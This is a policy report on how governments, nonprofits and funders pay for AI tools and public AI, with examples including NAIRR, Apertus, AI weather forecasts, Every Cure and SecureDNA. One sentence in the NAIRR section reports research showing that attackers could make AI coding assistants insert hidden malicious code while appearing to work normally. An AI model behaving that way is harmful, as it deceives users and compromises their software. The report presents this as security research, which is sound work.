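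Kremer's scheme seems better suited to an AI arms inspector, which has the problem he set out to solve, than to a forecaster, which companies already build. But the governments buying the inspector would have to agree on how to test it before anyone had built it, and a benchmark score alone would not show that they could trust it. Kremer's scheme pays only when users place orders, which guards against useless products. A commitment for AI tools could copy this by paying for each treaty inspection or mediation that the parties choose to use.

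The first commitment of this kind in AI pays for computer chips. Britain originally promised £100 million to buy chips that met set performance standards, a plan modelled on its Covid vaccine purchases, according to *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector*. The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* put the sum at £150 million by June 2026, and the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* said the awards were due that summer. Britain made the awards in December to three British companies, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, according to Business Quarter's *Britain awards £146.8m in AI hardware contracts* (2026).

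Daws (2026) reports in *UK backs three AI chip firms with major contracts* that the government calls the scheme the first of its kind. Under Kremer's design, any company that met the standard could claim the money. Britain instead chose three domestic suppliers, so its scheme is closer to an early order.

It is also doubtful that these companies needed the help. Fractile had raised more than £500 million a month earlier, according to EconoTimes' *UK Public Funds Back Fractile in AI Chip Round Above £500 Million* (2026), although public investors took part in that round. The UK government's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* reports that OLIX had raised $220 million. Investors may have been counting on the government's order, or may have been willing to fund the chips without it.

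### The government as first customer

A government can create a market through ordinary purchasing when it needs a product before anyone else can afford it. The standard example is the integrated circuit, which puts many electronic parts on one chip. Companies invented it with their own money, but in 1962 the US government bought the entire output, mostly for missiles and spacecraft, at about $50 a chip. According to the economist John Tilton's figures, manufacturers learned to make chips cheaply by filling large orders, and by 1968 the average price had fallen to $2.33 and private customers were buying most of the chips.

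Startups often struggle to win public contracts. In August 2026, Britain launched a scheme to help AI startups win them, with up to £100 million to spend. Contracts range from £250,000 to £10 million, and applicants do not need a minimum turnover or cash reserve, according to Sovereign AI's *Making procurement work for Britain's AI startups* (2026). The government can pay some companies upfront, and they keep the intellectual property. The government wants AI for hospital administration, defence and efficient computing, and tools for testing the security of AI agents, according to the UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*.

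Agent security testing fits this instrument well. Public bodies need it themselves, and the National Cyber Security Centre can judge whether it works. Banks and hospitals could buy the same product later. Letting companies keep the intellectual property helps them find those customers, but also lets them charge a high price for something the public helped pay for.

A tool that only governments will use, such as one that checks compliance with a treaty, needs lasting public contracts because no private market will take over. A government purchase of fact-checking tools could do harm if readers concluded that officials had chosen the verdicts, so a grant from an independent body would suit those tools better.

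Governments can also combine funding methods. The US Covid programme Operation Warp Speed paid much of the cost of developing Moderna's vaccine, so taxpayers carried most of the research risk. It also agreed to buy 100 million doses from Pfizer for $1.95 billion, but only if regulators authorised the vaccine, which left the research risk with Pfizer. IFP credits the programme, which also streamlined regulation, with helping to produce a vaccine in nine months, more than ten times the normal speed.

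### Does public money add to private work?

A grant adds nothing if the company would have done the same work with its own money. To measure a grant's effect, researchers need to know what would have happened without it. Comparing companies that won grants with those that were rejected is misleading because agencies try to choose the best applicants.

*Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) studied US Department of Energy grants to small companies. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition, and the budget determined how many received grants. Howell compared companies just above the cut-off with those just below it, since the two groups were similar. An early grant of about $150,000 raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%. It also increased patents and revenue, with the largest effects among companies that had the most trouble raising money. Howell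 argues that the grant paid for a prototype, which showed investors that the technology worked. Later grants of up to $1 million had much less effect.

The study shows that grants helped the companies that won them. It does not show whether the economy as a whole gained, because some of the venture capital might otherwise have gone to the companies that lost.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin, Li and Sampat estimated in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (2019) that an extra $10 million of funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) led to 2.7 more patents by private companies. About half of the resulting patents concerned a different disease from the one the money was meant for. The estimate relies on differences in funding between research projects of similar quality. These differences arise because the NIH divides its budget by disease, while its review panels rank proposals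 by scientific field, so a proposal can be funded under one disease's budget when a similar one is rejected under another's.

*The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, by Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, measures how government research funding affects companies' own research spending. Governments raise defence budgets because of wars and politics, not because a particular industry has promising ideas, so the economists used these changes to estimate the effect across industries in rich countries and companies in France. When government research funding for an industry rose by 10%, private research spending rose by roughly 5%. In an industry where the government spends $100 million and companies spend $400 million, an extra $10 million of public money would lead to about $20 million of new private spending.

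Other studies are less encouraging. Scott Wallsten studied the same federal small-business programme as Howell, but across several agencies, and found in 2000 that its grants replaced companies' own research spending almost dollar for dollar. Austan Goolsbee argued in 1998 that much public research money goes into higher pay for scientists and engineers, because their number cannot grow quickly. Moretti and colleagues checked for this and found that research employment had risen too.

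On the whole, the better-designed studies suggest that public funding attracts private investment rather than displacing it, at least for early grants to small companies and for basic research. They provide less evidence about large awards to companies that investors already like, such as Britain's chip contracts.

### What carries over to AI

Howell's result applies best to AI tools. A small grant can pay for a working version of a tool within weeks, and cheaper software lets the same grant pay for more. But Howell measured success partly by whether companies attracted venture capital. That is a good sign if a tool will eventually have customers, but it is irrelevant for tools that never will, such as one for mediation in a divided town. A tool that attracts investors easily may also not have needed a grant.

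The NIH study covers patents that appeared years after the grants, which would be too late for most AI tools. But it also found that half the benefits were in other diseases, which suggests paying for things with many possible uses, such as datasets and proof tools. ARIA did something similar when it moved £18 million from a specialised AI system to a general toolkit.

The defence estimates cover whole industries over several years, which gave researchers time to retrain or move. Experienced AI safety researchers are scarce now, so a sudden increase in funding could mostly raise their pay or move them between employers, as Goolsbee warned. The Alignment Project partly avoids this by recruiting mathematicians, economists and physicists from outside the field.

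Private donors have joined that project. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research AI alignment* announced $7.5 million (£5.6 million) for it, on the grounds that no single organisation can make advanced AI safe. Public funding appears to have attracted this private money, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the company would have spent it on safety research anyway.

### How public funding fails

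Most public funders work much more slowly than AI changes. The table compares several programmes with METR's estimate that the length of the tasks AI can complete has doubled every 131 days since 2023.

| Process | Duration | Growth in AI task length meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| ARIA's autumn 2026 cybersecurity call, from cut-off to decision | 1 month | 1.2 times |
| Alignment Project, from launch to announcement of awards | 7 months | 3 times |
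| Slowest US research grants, according to IFP | 20 months | 25 times |
| AI Cyber Challenge, from launch to final | 2 years | 48 times |

An applicant who waits 20 months may get money for a plan that no longer makes sense. A long contest reduces this problem because entrants can switch to new models as they appear. The Alignment Project had planned to tell applicants its decisions by November 19, 2025, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. It announced them publicly three months after that date.

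ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* call for cybersecurity proposals is a promising alternative. Teams can apply at any time, ARIA reviews proposals every quarter, and winners work in eight-week cycles. The autumn cut-off was October 31, and applicants were to hear by November 30, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. A team that just misses a cut-off must wait for the next one.

A badly chosen target is harder to spot because the results can look excellent. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, faulty repairs passed every automatic test. A government that rewarded the number of repairs without checking them by hand might pay for thousands of changes that leave software no safer. The usual sign of a bad target is that scores rise while the tool's intended users see no improvement.

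Governments can sometimes get better results by letting companies propose the technology instead of specifying it themselves. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje, Van Reenen and Wong, 2021) compared two kinds of US Air Force contract. In the older kind, officials described the technology they wanted, and winning had no measurable effect on a company's later venture capital, patents or other military sales. In the newer kind, companies proposed whatever they thought would be useful, and winning increased all three.

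The one effect of the older contracts was to make a company more likely to win further contracts from the same programme. This is typical of capture by contractors, where the same companies keep winning and hardly anyone outside the programme buys what they make. AI funders face another version of the problem, because they depend on the companies whose products they examine. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave the AI Cyber Challenge its language-model credits, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon support the Alignment Project. That is reasonable as long as the companies have no say in which projects win, but a fund that relies on them may hesitate to pay for research that could embarrass them.

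A tool can also succeed and then decay because its budget ended at launch. The first signs of decay are unanswered bug reports and a tool that still runs on last year's model. If a tool costs £2 million to build and £300,000 a year to maintain, it will cost £5 million over ten years, so a £2 million grant covers less than half. In May 2026, 19 months before the end of the programme, Ammann listed the care of ARIA's toolkit as an open question. ARIA has not yet settled who will maintain the code, write the documentation, set standards and keep contributors interested.

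## Should governments build and run AI systems themselves?

Governments can use grants, prizes and contracts to pay others to build AI systems. Some researchers and politicians want governments to provide "public AI", meaning computing power, data or models that public bodies own or control. The term covers things as different as a national rival to ChatGPT and a text message that tells farmers when the rains will start.

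### Four approaches

*The Global Rise of Public AI*, a Vanderbilt University study by Sitaraman and Parek (2025), compares the plans of nine governments. It divides AI into four layers: chips, data centres, models with their training data, and applications. A government can provide any of these layers, and the study identifies four approaches to doing so. The last column of the table gives the main drawback that Sitaraman and Parek see in each approach.

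| Approach | What the government does | Example | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsourced provision | Obtains AI resources from companies | India arranged access to more than 18,000 AI chips, which ten companies own and rent out at a discount | The government depends on the companies and learns little |
| Networked collaboration | Funds universities and research institutes to build shared resources | New York State pays for Empire AI, a computing centre that its universities guide | Matching companies takes a very large network and lasting political support |
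| State-corporate fusion | Invests in companies and steers them | In the United Arab Emirates, members of the royal families invest in AI and also head government agencies | Outsiders cannot easily tell public benefit from private gain |
| Public options | Builds and runs a resource that competes with private ones | Japan runs ABCI, a computing system open to researchers and companies | The government needs skilled staff and steady funding |

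Outsourcing is the fastest approach because companies already have what the government needs. But Sitaraman and Parek expect outsourcing to leave officials knowing less about AI, and therefore worse at buying and regulating it later. India planned to start with the cheapest bidders, and critics complained that startups were being offered outdated chips. Many of the programmes in the study were still plans or had just begun in May 2025, so its conclusions about the four approaches are mostly predictions.

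### The US National AI Research Resource

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024. It gives researchers and teachers computing power, data and models that they could not otherwise afford. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states used it in its first two and a half years.

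The pilot is only partly outsourced. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, estimated in 2024 that a single government supercomputer, Summit, provided 87.5% of the pilot's initial computing capacity. Sitaraman and Parek class the pilot as outsourced provision because companies such as Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic donate to it, but these private gifts, while useful, have been fairly small. NSF announced that Voltage Park had promised a million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, equivalent to running 114 chips for a year.

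CSET estimates that the whole pilot began with computing power equivalent to about 5,000 H100s, much of it shared with other kinds of research. Meta alone planned to buy more than 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024. All the computing time initially set aside for AI projects would have been enough to train GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, but not its successor, GPT-4. Summit was also due to shut down that October.

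Many useful studies need far less computing than that. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes a project in which researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette showed that an attacker could make AI coding assistants insert hidden malicious code while appearing to work normally. A company that sells a coding assistant has little reason to pay for that research and publish it. In another project, a team is training a model on 134 million captioned images to identify crop pests.

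NSF reports that many teams could not easily have done their work without the programme, but it does not compare them with similar teams that were turned down, a comparison Howell did make for energy grants. The number of awards may also overstate how much the programme is used. *After the Award* (2026), a study of ten programmes that give researchers access to AI, points out that a programme can count an award even if the researchers can't activate it or use it with their data.

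A White House-led task force asked for much more money than NAIRR has received. Its 2023 plan would have cost $2.6 billion over six years, according to *New Report Details Costs and Structure of a National AI Research Resource* (Stanford HAI, 2023). Most of that would have paid for computing, including $750 million of new equipment every two years, HPCwire reported. In September 2026, NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a centre that will run NAIRR, coordinate suppliers, build a website and support users. A month earlier, NSF had launched a $100 million programme that will start with ten regional AI hubs, according to *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (Bennet, 2026).

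Even this funding may not be secure. In May 2026 a committee of the House of Representatives approved a bill that would cut NSF's budget by about a fifth, less than the 54% cut the president had proposed, according to AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026). The National Academies' *NSF Cyberinfrastructure in an Age of Change and Challenge* (2026) warns that demand for research computing and the price of hardware are rising faster than public investment.

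### Switzerland's Apertus

In September 2025 two Swiss public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released a general-purpose model called Apertus. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,000 languages, with about 40% of the text not in English. Most models that companies call "open" come with only their weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Apertus's developers also published the training code and the means to reproduce the training data.

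Its developers estimated that the larger version would take about 90 days to train on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million chip hours. At an assumed price of $2 per chip hour, that would cost about $18 million, not counting staff and experiments. The training took about twice the computation that CSET estimated NAIRR had initially set aside for all its AI projects combined.

At its release, Apertus was competitive with Meta's Llama 3.1, released the year before, on tests of general knowledge and languages, but weaker at mathematics and programming. It showed that public institutions can build a large, documented model for a modest sum, though not one that rivals the best models.

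Anyone can download Apertus, but few people have the hardware to run the larger version. The telecoms company Swisscom offers it to businesses. According to *Position: If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026), the main host for everyone else is the Public AI Inference Utility, a nonprofit that provides free access using donated computing power from several countries.

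Open models built outside the large companies often attract relatively few users. Tan and colleagues report that in January 2026 one version of Llama 3.1 had about 6 million downloads a month, compared with 170,000 for a similar-sized model in the nonprofit OLMo family. More specialised models can do better. CLAP, which links sounds to descriptions, had 14 million downloads a month. The nonprofit LAION developed it with the help of public supercomputers.

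### Weather forecasts as a public service

Weather forecasting is the best example so far of widely used public AI. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which 35 countries support, put its AI model, AIFS, into regular service in February 2025.

A conventional forecast uses a supercomputer to solve equations for how air, heat and moisture move. AIFS learned instead from a reconstruction of the world's weather since 1979. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, predicts the state six hours ahead, and uses that prediction to make the next one. The centre reported that AIFS beat its physics-based model on many measures, by up to 20%, and used about a thousandth of the energy to make a forecast. But AIFS gives less local detail, and it still relies on the conventional system to estimate the starting state of the atmosphere.

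An early version took about a week to train on 64 chips, which would cost about $22,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Apertus took about 800 times as many chip-hours. The expensive part was the centre's archive, which draws on decades of public observations. Google, Huawei and Nvidia trained AI weather models on the archive before the centre had its own. The US weather service later built an AI forecast by adapting Google's GraphCast. Companies therefore made much of the early progress using public data, and public agencies turned that progress into a free daily service.

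In 2025 India's agriculture ministry used AI to tell farmers when the monsoon would reach their area. Farmers can lose their seed in a dry spell if they plant too early, and waiting too long shortens the growing season. Researchers at the University of Chicago helped combine AIFS, Google's NeuralGCM and more than a century of Indian rainfall records to make the forecasts. The ministry texted them to about 38 million farmers in 13 states, up to four weeks ahead. That year the monsoon started early and then stalled for about three weeks, as the forecasts had predicted.

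There is less evidence about how much the messages helped. In telephone surveys in two states, roughly a third to a half of farmers said they had changed their planting plans. The surveys had no comparison group and did not measure harvests or incomes. An earlier randomised trial in 250 villages in the state of Telangana gives better evidence that farmers act on monsoon forecasts, although it used an older kind of forecast. Farmers who learned that the rains would come later than they expected planted less land, while those who got good news spent more on seed and other inputs.

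A company would have struggled to make money from this forecasting service because each farmer could pay very little, and one who paid could share the forecast with the whole village. Google had already released its model for free. The remaining work was to adapt the models to Indian rainfall and reach the farmers, and the government had the rainfall records and phone numbers to do it.

### Arguments for public AI

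Tan and colleagues, some of whom work for the Public AI Network, which promotes public AI, focus on hosting. Ordinary free software costs little to run once written, but a large AI model needs chips, electricity and engineers for as long as people use it. Tan and colleagues compare open models to a free library so large that readers can't find a book without hiring a guide. The books are a public good, but only people who can pay for a guide can use them.

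A shared public host could also help improve open models. Developers learn a lot from users' questions and corrections. A company like OpenAI gathers this information in one place, whereas the many hosts of an open model each see a small part of it and rarely share it. A public host could pool the information, though it would need users' consent and strong privacy rules.

Free or cheap access to AI can also disappear. Alibaba withdrew the free version of its coding tool Qwen Code in April 2026, and Meta reportedly moved from open models towards closed ones. Tan and colleagues accept that commercial hosting of open models works today, and want public money to support it in case companies pull out.

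The accountability argument for public AI is that a public funder can require developers to show how a model works, admit auditors, and keep old versions for them to test. Tan and colleagues cite a proposed four-level scale for AI audits, whose top level would be strict enough for an international treaty. They place current private audits mostly at the bottom. But a government could get such access without owning a model, by requiring it in law or in a purchase contract.

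### Arguments against

Jeremy Nighohossian, an economist at the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, argues against government-built AI in *The government has no business in AI* (Washington Examiner, 2026). He expects a government model to be expensive because the state would have to compete with the richest companies in history for chips and engineers. He also expects members of Congress to fight over where to put the data centres.

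Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it first sold shares to the public in November, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). That is about 31 times what the US task force wanted to spend on NAIRR over six years.

Nighohossian also predicts that a government AI "would be obsolete before it was finished". *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that the computing used to train notable models has been doubling roughly every five months. At that rate it grows 28-fold in two years, which is how often the task force wanted to buy new equipment. Europe made this problem worse by dividing its public computing among many national-language models. Its largest joint project, OpenEuroLLM, now has more than 10 million chip hours, only slightly more than training Apertus would have needed. Tan and colleagues concede that its models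 so far are unremarkable.

Governments may also lack the necessary skills. Nighohossian cites the failed launch of HealthCare.gov, the US health insurance website, and the billions of dollars the tax agency needed to update its old systems. Tan and colleagues respond that GPS, the internet and the Hubble telescope show that governments can develop difficult technology. Those projects, however, had sustained funding for many years. Funding for AI programmes has been less steady. Britain cut funding for public AI computing after its 2024 election and later resumed it.

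His other concern is political control. Somebody has to decide which sources a model should trust, and a president could influence whether it gives more weight to the *Wall Street Journal* or the *New York Times*. Publishing the training data, as Apertus's developers did, would help outsiders notice some kinds of bias. The danger is smaller for a service with a narrow task and results that are easy to check. For example, a minister would gain little from changing a rain forecast, and farmers would soon see that it was wrong.

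Nighohossian thinks governments should use AI tools and are fairly good at distributing data and running programmes with clear rules. Providing the Indian forecasts was largely this kind of work.

### Should the state take over failing AI companies?

Security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders, in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), propose that the government take over the two companies if investors give up on them. They argue that the companies may never make a lasting profit, because their models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, and free competitors are only a little way behind. Yet many people find the models useful and would miss them. The government could run the companies' research as national laboratories overseen by Congress, and their data centres like public water or electricity utilities.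 The models could then serve the public without advertising.

Investors have not given up on AI companies. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market. Schneier and Sanders made their proposal in August, when technology shares were falling, and it applies only if the companies fail.

Public ownership would have problems even then. If free models are almost as good, the public would lose little when a company closed, and a government could host one for much less than running two leading laboratories would cost. Schneier and Sanders consider the companies' scientists and engineers remarkably talented, but would pay them on civil service scales and let anyone who objected leave. If many left, the government would own models that were losing value and have fewer people able to build new ones. Politicians would also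 gain direct influence over two of the world's most popular AI services.

A company's failure would also not prove a market gap. It might fail because competitors offer much the same thing for free. The case for public money would be stronger if the company had been doing something valuable that nobody else would continue, such as safety research, but the government could then fund only that work.

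### Two separate questions

People who argue about public AI often combine two questions. One is whether a country needs its own general model. The other is whether its government should run a particular service, such as monsoon forecasts, on whatever model works best.

The main reasons for a country to own a general model are independence and security. A government may fear that a foreign company will raise its prices or cut off access, or it may want local experts who understand the technology. These can be good reasons, but they have little to do with market gaps, because companies are competing hard to sell general models.

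Owning a model is also an expensive way to provide a service. Suppose a public advice line answers 10 million questions a year, each using 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens. At the prices Anthropic charges for Claude Fable 5.2, the model would cost $280,000 a year. Training a model like Apertus would cost more than 60 times that annual cost, and the government would still have to pay to run it.

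There are some exceptions. Companies may serve small languages badly. Swedish researchers trained GPT-SW3 for the Nordic languages because most large models concentrated on English and other widely used languages. A country might not trust a rival country's commercial model to inspect its weapons records. Researchers may also need a model whose training data they know completely, for example to test forecasting methods on a model trained only on old text. These exceptions involve particular kinds of model, and none requires a government to match OpenAI's latest release.

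Whether governments should run AI services bears much more directly on market gaps than whether they should build models. A service may be missing even when excellent models are cheap, because its users cannot pay, or because only the state holds the necessary records or can reach everyone who needs it. A government can fill this gap without training a general model. It can use a company's model, an open one or a small specialised one, as long as it keeps its own data and its own tests so that it can switch when a better model appears.

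## What can nonprofits and research groups supply?

Nonprofits and research groups usually have less money than governments, but they can move faster because a project can start as soon as one donor agrees. They still need money for staff and computing power, and they need people who will use the result.

### Five forms

| Form | What it does well | Usual weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit that runs a service | Keeps a tool working for people who cannot or will not pay | Needs new money every year | SecureDNA, which screens DNA orders |
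| Focused research organisation | Builds one tool or dataset with a full-time team | Someone else may have to take over when its time is up | The nonprofit that develops Lean |
| Fellowship | Tries many ideas cheaply | Projects may end when the stipends do | The Future of Life Foundation's fellowship on AI for human reasoning |
| Academic group | Invents methods and tests them rigorously | Careers depend on papers more than on maintenance | The cryptographers who helped design SecureDNA |
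| Funder | Spreads money over many projects and can stop the weak ones | Depends on others to do the work | Coefficient Giving |

The focused research organisation is the newest of these forms. A team typically works for about five years on a project too large for a university laboratory and too unprofitable for a startup. Its staff do not need to publish papers to advance their careers, so they can spend a year on tedious engineering. The time limit keeps the work narrow, but the team has to plan early for who will maintain the result.

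A project can begin as research and later become a service. University researchers in the United States, China, Denmark and Israel helped design SecureDNA, which a Swiss foundation offers as a service.

### Every Cure

Every Cure is a US nonprofit that uses AI to look for new uses for existing medicines. Companies rarely do this once a drug's patent has expired. Kennedy and Klemin explain why in *Announcing the Generic Drug Repurposing Fund* (2026). A company that paid for a trial might win a few years of exclusive rights to sell the drug for the new use, but doctors could prescribe a cheap generic version instead. A drug's chance of gaining a new approved use falls almost to zero in the years after generic versions arrive.

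The resulting delays can lead to many deaths. Tranexamic acid dates from the early 1960s, and its inventors hoped it would treat severe bleeding after childbirth. The World Health Organization did not recommend it as a standard treatment for this until 2017, after a large trial. According to Kennedy and Klemin, the drug cuts deaths from such bleeding by nearly a third if women receive it soon after delivery, and the bleeding still kills nearly 45,000 women a year.

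Every Cure's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes an AI platform that draws on published biomedical knowledge to score about 75 million drug-disease pairs. The nonprofit's medical team reviews more than 1,000 promising pairs a month, and the platform uses their verdicts to improve its ranking. At that pace, the team would need more than 6,000 years to review every pair, so a good treatment that the AI ranks low will probably not be found.

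By the end of 2025 the team had assessed about 8,000 pairs and put 99 through a medical review and 16 through a deeper one. A council of outside experts endorsed 11, and nine became active programmes. One is a laboratory study of whether injections of lidocaine, a common anaesthetic, make cancer less likely to return after surgery. Some of the ideas came from doctors and patients instead of the AI, so the number of active programmes does not measure how well the AI works.

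Most of the known money is for testing drugs on the list, which costs more than producing the list. ARPA-H, the US health research agency, awarded Every Cure $48.3 million to develop the platform. In February 2026 it agreed to provide up to $76 million more over three years for laboratory studies of at least 20 drug uses and clinical trials of ten, according to RARE Daily's *ARPA-H to Provide Every Cure up to $76 Million* (2026). Every Cure's *Press Releases* also list a five-year, $60 million commitment through the Audacious Project, which gathers money from large donors. ARPA-H's *MATRIX* says the agency wants other researchers to be able to use the platform's predictions for free.

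Other nonprofits are also paying for tests. Cures Within Reach (2026) has chosen three rare-disease clinical trials to check AI predictions. In December, Coefficient Giving launched a $135 million fund for new uses of generic drugs, mainly in poorer countries. It will concentrate on the late-stage trials that can change treatment guidelines, because many promising ideas stall at that stage.

There is still little evidence that Every Cure's AI has helped patients. The organization's report describes people who recovered from deadly illnesses after taking a repurposed drug, but these patients or their doctors had asked the co-founder, David Fajgenbaum, for help. Every Cure distinguishes these cases from its systematic search.

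A better candidate is a pair of drugs for Rosai-Dorfman disease, a rare immune disorder. Every Cure reports that the pair is now a preferred treatment option. It took part in a study of the pair, *Lenalidomide‐Dexamethasone as an Effective and Well‐Tolerated Treatment Option*, which combined patients' results with a computer analysis. However, doctors had begun a trial of the pair in June 2021, before Every Cure launched, so the AI did not discover it. The ten planned trials will be a much better test. Every Cure aims to bring repurposed treatments to patients with 15 to 25 diseases by 2030.

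### SecureDNA

SecureDNA checks synthetic DNA orders for free. DNA manufacturers have little commercial reason to pay for such checks. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) points out that the benefit goes mostly to the public, and that without good records investigators would struggle to trace misused DNA to the company that made it.

A screening service has to protect two secrets. A customer's order may be commercially valuable, and a list of dangerous sequences could help an attacker. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, describe how SecureDNA compares the two without revealing either:

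1. The manufacturer's computer cuts the order into short overlapping pieces and disguises each one with a random number.
2. A group of servers applies a secret key to the disguised pieces. Each server holds only a share of the key, so a hacker has to break into several at about the same time to steal it.
3. The manufacturer's computer removes the random numbers, which leaves a coded version of each piece.
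4. A database compares these codes with those of known hazards, which went through the same process, and reports any match.

The developers tested the system on 67 million base pairs (the units of DNA) from orders in the United States, Europe and China. It refused 0.41% of the sequences, all of them closely related to a listed hazard. This is good evidence that screening would seldom delay harmless research, but the test did not measure how many dangerous orders the system would miss.

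The prototype cost about $8,000 a year to run and could screen 10 billion base pairs in that time, or 80 cents per million base pairs. That figure excludes the researchers' salaries and the manufacturers' own computers. Baum and colleagues estimated that another $50,000 of hardware would be enough to screen all the DNA made in the world for the next five years.

The Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins University lists SecureDNA alongside competing screening tools, including one from the defence company RTX. IFP concludes that no manufacturer can now credibly say that checking sequences is too expensive. Yet many manufacturers still do not screen their orders properly. Checking who the customer is costs more, though one study found that AI could cut the cost from $14.04 to $1.18 per customer.

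A free tool is therefore not enough. In IFP's model of an attacker's choices, raising the share of manufacturers that screen from 10% to 20% makes almost no difference, because the attacker can easily use one that doesn't. The benefit grows quickly only above 50–60%. IFP does not think voluntary screening will reach that level and wants governments to require it. SecureDNA helps indirectly, since a law is easier to pass when companies can comply cheaply.

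On November 5, 2026, the White House released a national DNA screening policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that the policy applies to federally funded science and asks Congress to cover everyone else.

### The human reasoning fellowship

In 2025 the Future of Life Foundation ran a 12-week fellowship for people who wanted to build epistemic and coordination tools. According to the foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*, fellows would receive $25,000–50,000 each, a shared office in the San Francisco Bay Area and advice from experts. They would plan a project, build a prototype and present it to possible funders. The foundation offered some of them further support or help in starting an organisation.

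Stipends for ten fellows would cost $250,000–500,000, which would be a low price if one of them started an organisation that lasted. If none did, the money would have paid for training, some prototypes and perhaps a few lessons about what does not work.

It is unclear how many of the fellows' projects survived into 2026. The foundation helped pay for the software that wrote the first approved AI note on X, but X's own system soon took over most of that work, so even a successful prototype may be useful mainly as a demonstration. A donor could judge a fellowship like this by asking, a year later, which prototypes still have users outside the fellowship and who pays to run them.

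### Data for poorly served languages

Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, studied what holds back useful AI in poorer countries, partly by interviewing 13 experts. Coefficient Giving commissioned the study, which ended in January 2026. The researchers expect companies to keep improving their models in languages such as Swahili and Hausa, but they expect languages with little text online to remain poorly supported because serving their speakers brings in almost no revenue.

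Existing data often doesn't match what people need. AI work on farming had concentrated on maize, but Digital Green, which runs an AI advice service for farmers, found that only about 1% of questions were about it. When the health nonprofit Jacaranda Health expanded from Kenya to Ghana, it found little written material in the Twi language and even less recorded speech. Many of its intended users there cannot read, so they need a tool they can talk to.

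Rethink Priorities recommends helping nonprofits fine-tune a model for their own subject in languages that general models already handle fairly well. Jacaranda spent $50,000 learning how to do this and then about $3,000 for each additional language. At those prices, ten languages would cost less than $80,000. The resulting models can sort messages by urgency and choose among prewritten answers, but they are not fluent.

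Rethink Priorities considered 23 ways to remove obstacles to AI in poorer countries, and fine-tuning was the only one in which it had even medium confidence. But Jacaranda's technology director said he would not choose fine-tuning if he were starting today, because the field has changed so much. Funders should check whether an unmodified model can now do the job before they pay to adapt one.

For languages with very little data, someone has to make new recordings of speakers. An expert told Rethink Priorities that community-led projects can run for years and produce only a few hours of usable speech. Some communities also want to control their recordings rather than publish them, while funders often want data that anyone can use. A funder who insists on open data may get no recordings, but data under a community's control will help fewer developers.

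Several nonprofits already pay for this kind of work. The Lacuna Fund has awarded about $30 million for datasets from poorer countries, and volunteers for Mozilla's Common Voice have recorded speech in more than 100 languages. Rethink Priorities very roughly estimates that donors and aid agencies have committed $302 million since 2017 to useful AI in poorer countries, or about $33 million a year.

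### More money than organisations?

Much larger sums may be coming. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI, committed $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", by which it meant protecting society from AI's risks, much as the cybersecurity industry protects internet users. In March 2026 it said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year on health research, AI resilience, jobs and community programmes. If a tenth of that went to resilience, it would be about three times the yearly total that Rethink Priorities estimates for AI in poorer countries.

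EA Funds, which makes grants on behalf of many donors, expects charitable funding to grow faster than the number of organisations able to use it. It cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that people who became rich from AI could add $37–100 billion a year to intended charitable spending. A nonprofit can't use a large donation well until it has managers, staff and a plan, which take time to build. EA Funds therefore wants to support new organisations before most of the money arrives.

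EA Funds is closing its Long-Term Future Fund, which made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, and replacing it with a Transformative AI Fund. Most of the new fund's grants will be below $150,000. EA Funds argues that a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot project happens, and that many large funders do not make grants that small. It expects most of its grants to achieve little or nothing and hopes that a few big successes will make up for them.

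Coefficient Giving is also looking for founders through Project Tailwind, which invites proposals for ambitious AI safety initiatives on the grounds that "no one owns" some critical problems. DNA screening is one example. Benchtop synthesisers let laboratories make DNA themselves, so these machines need their own safeguards. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) write for the biosecurity nonprofit Sentinel Bio that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing them. IFP counts fewer than 50 people worldwide working full-time on any part of DNA synthesis security and wants five times as many.

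This supports the view that organisations are scarce, but some of them are also short of money. A billion-dollar foundation can't help a two-person team until someone finds the team, checks its plan and quickly sends a small payment. The Transformative AI Fund started with only about $1 million, enough for six or seven grants of $150,000, and is asking for more. However, EA Funds has an interest in persuading donors that early grants are urgent.

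### Computing power, staff and users

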